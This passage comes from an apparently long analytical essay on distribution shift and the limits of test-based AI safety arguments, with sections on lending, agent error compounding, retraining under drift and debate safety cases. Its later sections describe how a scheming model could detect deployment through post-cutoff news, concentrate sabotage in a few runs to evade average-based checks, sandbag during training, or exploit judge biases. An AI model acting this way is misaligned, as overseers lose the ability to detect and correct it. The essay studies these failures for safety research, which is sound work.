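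These medical arguments rest on theory, simulations and invented cases, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Farina and Perdomo cite a real example from Wisconsin, where schools received scores estimating each student's chance of graduating on time. They report that the chance of graduating jumped at the cutoff for intervention. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so it is hard to know what would have caused such a jump.

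### Loans, rankings and missing outcomes

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can mislead a lender even when its model has no effect on applicants. In the paper's simplest example, every applicant would repay, but the first model accepts only one type, which makes up 10% of applicants. The model has a single parameter, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the accepted type while lowering it for the other. Since all the accepted applicants repay, retraining pushes the parameter as high as it can go. This lowers the predicted chance of repayment for the other 90%, and the lender never collects the data that would correct the model because it keeps rejecting them.

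Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the rejected applicants' features and a range of plausible repayment rates for them. The lender then chooses the model that does best under a pessimistic assumption within that range. This limits how far each retraining can be from the result that complete data would give, and in a simulation of lending it performed almost as well as training on everyone's outcomes. The guarantee becomes less useful as the range widens, and a lender with no information about rejected applicants would have to use 0% to 100%. The Lending Club audits described earlier also lack outcomes for rejected applicants, since they cover only loans that were made.

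People can also change their inputs to get a better result. Perdomo and colleagues simulate borrowers who adjust features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk without changing their actual chance of default. Similarly, if a search engine ranks pages higher when they repeat the words of a query, site owners will add those words, and repetition will become weaker evidence that a page is useful. Retraining can reduce the weight given to repetition, but site owners can then adapt to the new rule. Under the 2020 theorem, this cycle of retraining and adaptation converges if the owners' response is weak enough.

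### Feedback in language

Language models affect the text that later models learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the web contains AI-written or AI-edited text, using 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. It corrects for detector errors using error rates measured on labeled texts and on pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained such text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

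The share was 27.5% on the websites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones. A developer who trains mainly on prominent sites would therefore collect less AI-written text than one who samples the whole web. These figures measure how much model output is available for training, but not how it changes the models trained on it. Hardt cites research in which repeated training on generated text made models lose variety, and other research in which adding real data prevented such a loss.

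People's own language may be changing too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common soon after its release, and the analysis attributed the rise to ChatGPT by comparing it with an estimate of what would have happened without the release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate shift toward such words in unscripted speech, but cautions that models may have amplified an existing trend.

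Language models can also lead people to write less like them. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) report that "delve" became much rarer in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people identified it in early 2024 as a word that ChatGPT overuses. Meanwhile "significant", which ChatGPT also uses unusually often, kept becoming more common. Some authors probably began to remove words that readers associated with AI.

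### Agents and compounding errors

An agent changes its inputs within a single task, without any retraining. If a coding agent runs the wrong command, the resulting error message and altered files become part of its next input. Its training examples may include few such situations, which would make another mistake more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed this problem for models that learn to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a model chooses the wrong action in a fraction e of the situations the expert encounters, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the model's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount on the order of e × T².

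The square arises because the model can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can lead to errors in all the remaining steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, a model whose mistakes never affected later inputs would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. If the first mistake instead led to unfamiliar situations in which every later action was wrong, the average would be about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps would raise that average to about 19, nearly four times as many.

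A low error rate in situations the expert encounters is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on a long task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses this problem with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first model learns from the expert's runs. The model then performs the task, and the expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches. The developer adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new model on all of them, and repeats the process. In a racing game used to test DAgger, for example, the training data could include what a player sees after steering off course, which a skilled driver would rarely encounter.

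DAgger reduces the extra cost to about u × e × T, where e is now the error rate on the situations the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. With an error rate of 0.1% and a u of 3, the extra cost over 100 steps is about 0.3. But the new error rate may be higher than the old one, because situations that follow a mistake can be harder.

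Even an expert can't recover from some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file that the agent needs for the rest of the task. In these cases, u can be as large as T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the model can ask the expert for help during training.

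## Whether retraining, broader data or restricted use can keep inputs inside

Developers can try to bring the training distribution closer to the inputs a system receives by retraining on recent data or by training on more varied data from the start. They can also restrict the system's use to inputs that resemble its training data.

### Retraining on a moving distribution

Anyone who retrains a model has to decide how far back the training data should go. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, review the theory behind this choice. Suppose the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes moves by a total variation distance of at most D from each example to the next, and the developer trains on the latest n examples. The excess error is how much worse the model does on current cases than the best model of its kind. Apart from constant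 factors, it is at most

√(d/n) + nD.

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. It also depends on the model's complexity, d, the largest number of examples that models of this kind can label in every possible way. The second term is drift error. The oldest example is about n steps old, so its distribution can differ from the current one by up to nD.

The table shows the trade-off for d = 10 and D = one in a million, with the constants set to 1.

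| Latest examples used | Sampling error (points) | Drift error (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 13,600 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

Here the total never falls below 4.1 points, whereas with a fixed distribution it would fall toward zero as the data accumulated. In general, the total reaches its minimum of about 1.9 × (dD)^(1/3) when n = (d/4D²)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, halving this minimum error would require the distribution to move one-eighth as fast. Mazzetto and Upfal describe this rate as tight, meaning that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

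A similar limit applies to the inputs themselves. According to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024), if inputs come in k kinds, the best estimate of their current distribution can be off by a total variation distance of order (kD)^(1/3). Even an ideal choice of recent data therefore doesn't guarantee an exact match with current inputs.

Retraining works best when drift comes in rare jumps, because error can keep falling during the stable periods between them. The developer doesn't need to know the rate of drift in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the number of recent examples it uses. It stops when the estimates from the latest n and the latest 2n examples differ by more than sampling error could explain. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best choice of n would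 guarantee.

Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues found the same pattern at the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, they used 1.09 million transactions from 5.6 years to train models that predict whether the bank will accept or refuse a transaction. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Averaged over several retraining schedules, the score was 0.572 with the latest 50,000 transactions, 0.586 with the latest 400,000 and 0.584 with all of them. Adding the transactions older than the latest 400,000 didn't help, though it lowered the score only slightly. In Toronto, too, updating a model on longer periods of data sometimes made it worse.

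### Late outcomes and slow approval

The theory assumes that the developer learns each outcome immediately. If outcomes arrive L examples late, the newest usable example is L steps old. This can add as much as LD to the drift error, however much data the developer uses. In the example above, a delay of 10,000 examples could add one percentage point. The delay is especially long in credit. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx* that if a model predicts whether borrowers will fall 90 days behind within a year, its newest training data are already a year old when it goes into use.

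A new model also has to pass checks before anyone can use it. At BGL BNP Paribas, outcomes typically took 10 days to arrive and approval of a new model took 28. Simonetto and colleagues tested fixed retraining schedules and drift detectors, which trigger retraining when the data or the model's errors appear to change. Ignoring the two delays overstated by up to 39.86% how much the detectors could limit the loss of performance. The best score itself fell much less, from 0.5909 without the delays to 0.5871 with them. The researchers estimate that a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the drop amounts to roughly 1,100 transactions.

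Detectors were worth using despite the delays. One that tracked the model's errors gave better results with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule with 136. But on a dataset of electricity prices with the same delays, no retraining schedule did better than leaving the original model alone. When Simonetto and colleagues cut the total delay from 38 days to 10, retraining became worthwhile again. If conditions change faster than a new model can reach users, each update may arrive after the conditions it learned have passed.

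### Retraining only when needed

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four ways of maintaining a credit model. They trained it on loans made before 2010 and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. In one of the four, the selective policy, they measured how much applicants had changed and, when the change was large enough, also used the model's recent performance to choose between recalibrating and retraining it. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

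| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Intervene selectively | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The selective policy cost about 73% less than yearly retraining and achieved about 62% of its AUROC gain. But it improved calibration only slightly, and yearly recalibration improved it more at a lower cost. The 73% saving depends on the assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration.

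A real lender would probably do worse with this policy than Rahman and Tabassum did in their test, because they chose its thresholds using data from the same years on which they tested it. They also treated each year's defaults as known by the following year, when many of the loans would still have been running. No retraining schedule solves the feedback problem described earlier, in which retraining can settle on a bad model or never settle.

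### Testing the new version

Retraining produces a new model, so test results for the old one don't strictly apply to it. If the hospital in the earlier example retrained every quarter and repeated its 15,000-patient test on each new model, it would need 60,000 new test patients a year. It could get the same assurance from fewer patients only by assuming something about how similar the models are.

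The FDA's predetermined change control plans are a practical compromise, because each retrained version must meet criteria the agency approved in advance. The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster if its sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A version that is 20% faster and just as accurate needs no new submission, but using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug would require one, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

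Manufacturers must also compare each new version with the original device. This prevents a gradual decline that comparisons with the previous version might miss, since ten updates could each make a device one percentage point worse and still look acceptable individually. Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a lung disease, has gone through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on test patients who were not in the training data.

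Other regulators are moving in the same direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification but exempts changes that the provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed those definitions must be. These plans can check only what someone has decided to measure, so a new version could meet every target for overall accuracy and still give different results for a rare group of patients than the old one did.

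### Training on broader data

Varied training data can prepare a model for changes before they happen, which retraining can't do. The mortgage model described earlier, for example, might have been better prepared for the financial crisis if its training data had included a previous recession. Collections of web text are much more varied, covering many recessions, epidemics, professions and programming languages. Much of what looks new in later inputs is something familiar that has become more common, as with popular Twitter queries. A model that can search the web can also use current facts missing from its training data.

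A simple calculation supports this case. Suppose that a share w of the training distribution consists of cases exactly like those in one particular use. Every mistake on those cases also counts toward the model's overall error rate, so

error rate in that use ≤ overall error rate / w.

If a model is wrong in 0.1% of cases across the training distribution and one use makes up 10% of that distribution, the error rate in that use is at most 1%. If the use makes up only 1%, the limit is 10%. This calculation holds for any model, and the developer doesn't have to know which use will come next as long as the training distribution includes it.

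Broader data puts more individual inputs within the support, but it makes the training distribution less like any one stream of inputs. If a use makes up a share w of the training data and the rest is nothing like it, the total variation distance between training and deployment is 1 − w, or 0.99 when w is 1%. The guarantee is also weak for rare disasters. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million in a use that makes up 1% of the training distribution would require an overall rate of one in 100 million.

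For situations that did not exist when training ended, w is zero and the rule gives no guarantee. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that training can't cover every situation a general-purpose system will meet, partly because new ones keep arising. In Plaut's example, a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered counters finds a vase in its way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with the robot's training. Adding vases to the training data would solve only this case.

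Combinations of inputs are also hard to cover in training, because their number grows much faster than the number of parts. An agent with access to 1,000 tools could use any of about 166 million sets of three. Its developers could include every tool in training but only a tiny fraction of those sets. The agent can often handle a new set well by combining what it learned about the tools separately, but the set is still unfamiliar to it.

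Developers can also make a model less sensitive to the changes they expect. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) finds that covariate shift harms a frozen model most when inputs move in directions to which the model's output is sensitive. If a hospital's patients grow older, a model that depends heavily on age is at greater risk than one that barely uses it. Landers tested the approach on 128 measurements from gas sensors, whose readings drift over time. Before deployment, Landers estimated four likely directions of drift and trained the model to respond less to movement along them. This worked better than using random directions, and adding a weaker penalty on all other directions improved the results further. But the method depends on predicting the drift correctly, and it can't correct for concept drift.

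### Restricting use

The third approach limits where people use the model, without changing the model itself. Makers of automated vehicles, for example, declare a system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and weather in which it may operate. Such limits can matter a lot. Far fewer of the Vanderbilt suicide-risk model's alerts were correct once the hospital extended it beyond the kinds of patients it originally covered.

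Declared conditions restrict only the variables they mention. Restricting a model to adults on general wards doesn't stop those adults from becoming older, catching a new virus or receiving different treatment. Developers can add an input filter, which checks each case and sends unfamiliar ones to a person. Like the credit monitors described earlier, a filter can miss concept drift, because concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged.

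Filters that flag unfamiliar inputs also raise many false alarms when such inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a filter catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Someone has to deal with every flagged case, and a hospital can't refuse to treat a patient because their readings are unusual.

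### How well systems recognize unfamiliar situations

Researchers have mostly tested novelty detection on tasks such as classifying images, but Plaut describes a test on an agent playing a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When Plaut and colleagues moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall. They then let the agent ask for help, which handed control to an expert player for the rest of the level.

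Sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than asking for help in randomly chosen levels. One of the two best methods asked when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other asked at random moments during play, so it was more likely to ask the longer the agent went without finishing the level. This second method didn't detect anything unfamiliar, and it worked because running to the wall did no harm in the game. Where mistakes are harmful, the agent might make one before asking. Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those in most earlier research.

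The probabilities a language model assigns to its answers can help identify which ones are more likely to be wrong. Plaut and colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each model's chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities were poorly calibrated, but answers with higher probabilities still tended to be correct more often. A developer could therefore make a model abstain when the probability is below a cutoff, but would have to choose the cutoff by testing, because answers assigned a probability of 90% might be correct much less than 90% of the time.

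Telling agents when to stop has given better results. In a study that Plaut supervised, 12 language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools, and another model rated the results from 0 to 3. Instructions to quit in specified risky situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. The study didn't include a prompt that urged caution without offering the option to quit, so the general emphasis on safety may explain some of the gain. It also measured responses to risk rather than to unfamiliar inputs, and a risky request can closely resemble the training data.

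Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent can do nearly as well as an expert by asking for help in unfamiliar situations, while asking less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how much each situation differs from its past experience, and the CoinRun detectors were far less accurate than that.

### Go

The board game Go offers almost ideal conditions for all three approaches. Its rules never change, so the best move in a given position doesn't change, and there is no concept drift. A program can generate huge amounts of training data by playing against itself, and it gets the result as soon as each game ends. The program's inputs are limited to legal positions.

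In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, running at superhuman settings. The opponent won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

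Every position in these games was legal, so restricting inputs to legal positions would not have excluded them. But Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and KataGo's games against itself had probably included very few like these. Which positions come up depends on the opponent as well as the rules, and this opponent had practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo to find its weaknesses. Ordinary players would reach such positions much less often.

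Adding the missing positions to a Go AI's training data did not stop new attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the original attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same ring attack.

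## The safety argument from in-distribution behaviour, premise by premise

KataGo's record of superhuman play was good evidence about ordinary games of Go, but not about games against an opponent trained to exploit it. A developer who infers from good test results that a system will be safe in use can make the same mistake. The in-distribution safety argument has three premises:

1. The system behaves acceptably on its training distribution.
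2. The inputs it receives in deployment come from that distribution.
3. An acceptable average rate of failure is good enough, given what a failure would cost.

If all three are true, the system is acceptably safe in use. A frozen model has the same expected failure rate whenever its inputs come from the same distribution, whatever its motives. Even a model disposed to misbehave only after deployment would need some sign that deployment had begun, and inputs from an identical distribution contain no such sign.

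### Who has used the argument

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) come close to relying on this argument. They reject the idea that AI systems will probably learn to scheme, meaning to pretend to cooperate while pursuing hidden goals. They think training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

One reader replied that training selects for good behavior only in situations on the training distribution, and that anyone who treats this as equivalent to selecting for good behavior in general should say so. The reader recalled a standard opinion from some years earlier that an AI operating on its training distribution would not suddenly betray anyone, partly because it could not tell whether it was still in training.

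Plaut reasons in the opposite direction, from bad behaviour to its cause. Developers presumably wouldn't deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. Plaut calls this a simplified argument with exceptions, but expects the inputs to shift and so does not use it to show that any system is safe.

### Whether the system behaved well in training

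The usual reason to believe that a deployed system behaved well in training is that its developers chose to deploy it. As Plaut asks, "otherwise, why was it deployed?" Testing does reveal most of the common failures. Plaut makes exceptions for failures too rare for anyone to notice and failures that developers found but considered acceptable.

A harder problem is that test results depend on the graders' judgment of the system's behavior, which can be wrong. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives the examples of an AI that takes many complicated actions in a field its overseers barely understand, and an AI whose honesty they cannot check. If the graders unknowingly reward lying or cheating, training can make the system more likely to lie or cheat.

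Suppose an AI research assistant sometimes makes careless mistakes and sometimes invents data, and the graders notice only the carelessness. Training will remove most of the careless mistakes, because they lower the model's reward, but not the inventions. If the same graders then check a million test answers and find no failures, they have good evidence that careless mistakes are rare but no evidence about invented data. Even if deployment inputs exactly matched the training inputs, the model would keep inventing data at the same rate.

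Better grading is the natural remedy, and one proposal for it appears below. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a system that has learned to cheat on tasks through flawed grading will try to seize power when it gets the chance, since nobody knows exactly which flaws in training lead to which kinds of behavior later.

Even with perfect grading, some failures would remain, because recognizing bad behavior is easier than eliminating it. Carlsmith's example is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers can tell when a jailbreak has worked, and their models can refuse, but training has not made them do so reliably.

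A model that becomes more capable during training may find harmful options that earlier, tested versions could not, even on the same inputs.

### Whether deployment inputs match

Taken literally, the premise that deployment inputs come from the training distribution is false for nearly every system discussed so far, including some medical models that kept ranking patients well. The mix of messages people sent to ChatGPT shifted by a total variation distance of at least 0.20 in a year. If a language model's prompts include the current date, the distance between its training and deployment inputs is 1, as it is for dated hospital records.

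This also undermines the idea that a model can't detect whether it is still in training. At a distance of 0.20, the best possible classifier would be right only 60% of the time on equal numbers of training and deployment inputs. But a model disposed to misbehave in deployment needs only a few inputs that could not have occurred in training, such as a news report about an event after its cutoff, and it can behave well the rest of the time.

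A more plausible version of the premise is that deployment inputs differ from training inputs, but not in ways that matter for safety. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if it has never been tested there. Language models give some support to this view. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader points out that assistants can follow instructions in other languages even though they learned to follow instructions from English examples.

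Whether a difference matters depends on what the system has learned, which the training data may not reveal. Another reader describes a tank detector trained on photographs in which every tank appears by day and every empty forest by night. The detector might have learned to recognize tanks or daylight, and its training accuracy would be perfect in either case. Tanks at night are a problem only if the detector relies on daylight, but a developer would need evidence from outside the training distribution to rule that out.

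The same reader expects larger differences in future. An AI agent might train on one kind of task and then work on another in a large data center, after copies of it have made discoveries that change what it knows and can do. Developers could respond by increasing a system's autonomy in small steps, each taking it only slightly beyond what they have tested. They would have to repeat the tests after each step, since 20 steps of 0.01 can add up to a distance of 0.20. This approach also assumes that abilities grow smoothly. If an important ability appears suddenly, a small increase in autonomy could greatly change what the system can do.

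### A million tests and a shift of 0.01

Suppose a developer runs a million independent tests on inputs from the training distribution, with reliable graders, and observes no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than this.

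Suppose that the joint distribution of inputs and correct behavior shifts by a total variation distance of 0.01. By the bound derived earlier, the failure rate can rise by at most that distance, so its upper limit becomes 0.000003 + 0.01, or about 1 in 100. The table shows the limit for other distances.

| Total variation distance | Guaranteed limit on failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
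| 0.000001 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 103 |
| 0.01 | 10,003 |
| 0.20 | 200,003 |

More testing on the old distribution barely lowers the limit. A billion tests without a failure would reduce the first part from 3 in a million to 3 in a billion, but the 0.01 would remain. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 after the original million tests, the developer would have to know that the distance was less than 0.000007. This calculation needs an upper limit on the distance, but practical methods mostly give lower limits.

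After the shift, the million tests no longer rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 100, so the developer needs some other reason to expect good behavior on the inputs that have become more common. The system would reach that rate only if it failed on practically all of the inputs that account for the shift. Its actual failure rate might still be 3 in a million, or zero.

One such reason would be that all of those inputs were already fairly common in training. If no case has become more than c times as frequent, the failure rate can't be more than c times as high. In the earlier example of a hospital's three age bands, the largest relative increase was in patients over 80, whose share rose from 20% to 28%, a factor of 1.4. If nothing else about the patients changed, a limit of 3 failures per million would rise only to 4.2, although the total variation distance was 0.10.

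A large shift among familiar inputs can therefore weaken a guarantee less than a tiny shift toward new ones. If an input never occurred in training, c is infinite and this rule gives no guarantee. When inputs are detailed, it is also hard to verify that no case has become much more common.

### Whether a low average failure rate is enough

For many systems, people require only a low average failure rate. When a search engine ranks one page badly, the user loses a few seconds, and people also accept occasional errors from doctors and loan officers. Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on how many failures it produces and whether anyone can undo them.

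Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when a system handles enough messages. The United Nations University article mentioned earlier puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure rate of 3 in a million would produce 7,500 failures a day. If each failure wasted a minute, the total would be 125 hours, a small loss for a service of that size. If one failure in a thousand led to a serious injury, there would be seven or eight serious injuries a day.

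When a single failure can be irreversible, safety depends on the chance that one ever happens. With a failure rate of 3 in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent uses is about 95%. To keep that chance below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Showing this by testing would take roughly 300 million independent tests without a failure.

Developers may be unable to test directly for the worst failures. To find out whether an AI would refuse a real opportunity to take control from people, someone would have to give it that opportunity, and they could not try again if it accepted. Carlsmith calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to test on inputs they have deliberately made safe, which differ from the dangerous inputs that matter most, and hope that the good behavior extends to those.

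Plaut uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why learning from experience doesn't solve this. An agent chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the other gives 0 forever, but the agent can't tell which is which until it has chosen, when the knowledge can no longer help. Plaut notes that even many theoretical results on safe learning assume that no single mistake is too damaging.

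Still, people sometimes succeed at dangerous things on the first attempt. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing. Developers can also reduce the stakes by keeping backups, limiting an agent's permissions or requiring human approval for irreversible actions. The system's safety then depends on those measures as well as on its failure rate.

### Correcting errors before they add up

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, drops the requirement that deployment inputs match the training distribution. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before much harm accumulates. This works only if no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or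 seize resources from people.

The formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions, and k is the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. The third, ρ, is the most that any one decision can matter, assuming that the system makes aligned decisions (ones that serve people's intentions) from then on. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most on the order of

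ρk√T.

Suppose one decision can cost at most $10 and the delay is 100 decisions. With constants set to 1, the total loss over a million decisions is at most $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. This limit grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss shrinks toward zero.

The derivation compares the two systems one decision at a time. Because ρ is defined on the assumption that all later decisions are aligned, the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions. The theory of online learning, in which a model updates as data arrive, can bound that sum without assuming that inputs come from a fixed distribution.

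The proof requires a convex loss, meaning one where every local minimum is also a global minimum, and neural networks don't have one. Christiano argues informally that a similar limit should apply to them and would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. The basic version of the theory also compares the system with a single fixed model. That is reasonable under covariate shift, since one good model could be right about both old and new inputs. Under continuing concept drift, no fixed model stays right, and the gap between the system's average loss and that of an up-to-date model may never close. Mazzetto and Upfal's analysis of retraining, described earlier, gives a minimum error of this kind.

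A long delay is also a problem. The formula is informative only if it gives a value smaller than the worst possible loss, ρT, which requires T to be larger than k². A delay of 100 therefore requires more than 10,000 decisions. Lending Club's data include about 377,000 loans from 2015, so if outcomes took a year to arrive, T would have to exceed 140 billion loans. A sharper analysis might give a lower number, but feedback that slow would still make it hard to correct errors before they add up.

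Christiano's argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was. He doesn't claim that low-stakes settings are safe without one. Even if every large change to society had to happen in thousands of tiny steps, AI systems could still make things much worse through steps that no human understood.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

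The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. A separate copy of the model discusses research plans with staff but can't run code, and this copy would need its own safety argument.

To make grading more accurate, the developers train the model through debates. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one AI breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model trained to imitate human judges decides the last, simplest claims. The idea is that people can judge small claims even when they can't judge the whole answer, and that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters.

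The safety case then depends on four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training in deployment keeps the error rate from drifting above a set limit.
- An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument relies on continued training instead of the premise that deployment inputs match the training distribution. The developers use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and regularly retrain the model on the results. Deployment inputs therefore become training inputs after a short delay, so a model that behaved well only while its behavior affected its training would have no safe time to stop behaving well. The final paper gets a stricter check and must hold up in several separate debates.

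Buhl and colleagues also add a term, ρε′T, to Christiano's formula to account for imperfect grading, where ε′ is the fraction of wrong answers that remains after debate training. If ε′ is 0.1% and a decision can cost at most $10, this adds 1 cent per decision. Unlike the rest of the loss, this cent doesn't shrink with time, because retraining on the same flawed judgments can't remove it.

To support the claim about outcomes, they assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with in one run. This argument needs a limit on the errors in each run, which an average error rate doesn't provide. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average is then 10 bad actions per run. If errors were independent, a run with 50 would be practically impossible.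 But an agent that wanted to sabotage the research might take 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others, which gives the same average.

Other parts of the argument are also unfinished. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, and there is no reliable way yet to show that it hasn't. Human judges may share biases that debaters can exploit. Continued training might make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer actions to do harm. Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

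They accept that the approach fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors could be disastrous, because retraining happens only after an error. One possible extension is to evaluate several proposed actions before the system carries any out. This would catch some errors in time, but an action that fooled the judges would still get through.

### Relying on what the system cares about

People often trust each other to behave well in situations that have never arisen. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. His confidence comes from knowing what sort of person the friend is. A similar argument for an AI would infer from the AI's motivations that it will behave well on unfamiliar inputs.

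Carlsmith points out that an AI has to be safe only on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, so the argument doesn't require good behavior on every possible input. His plan is to get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure it isn't faking this. Developers would then study how its behavior changes in new situations and give it instructions that rule out harmful actions. Evidence could come from very large numbers of behavioral tests and research on the model's internal workings.

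In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) considers the objection that the motivations of AI systems will be too strange to trust. He compares these systems to image classifiers, which make errors no human would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use outside their training distribution. An AI that pursued some goal without limit would need almost exactly the right goal, but Carlsmith thinks a strong aversion to certain kinds of action could be enough for an AI that follows instructions. Such an AI would avoid actions that involve lying, for example, rather than try to minimize the total number of lies in the world.

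This makes the argument more tolerant of flaws but doesn't show that the aversion will survive in new situations. An AI that badly wants some result may find a harmful route that its aversions don't cover, such as misleading people without technically lying. Carlsmith also concedes that strange motivations make an AI's behavior on unfamiliar inputs harder to predict. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motivations to restrain AI systems smarter than humans, though he is less pessimistic than some other writers. He wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic and was speaking for himself.

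Evidence about a model's motivations could give a reason to expect good behavior on new inputs, which test results on the training distribution can't. But developers have known their models for only months, and people have much more experience predicting friends than predicting AI systems. A model that was faking cooperation would also produce the same test results as a sincere one, until it received an input that made it worthwhile to stop cooperating.

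### Whether "distribution shift" explains anything

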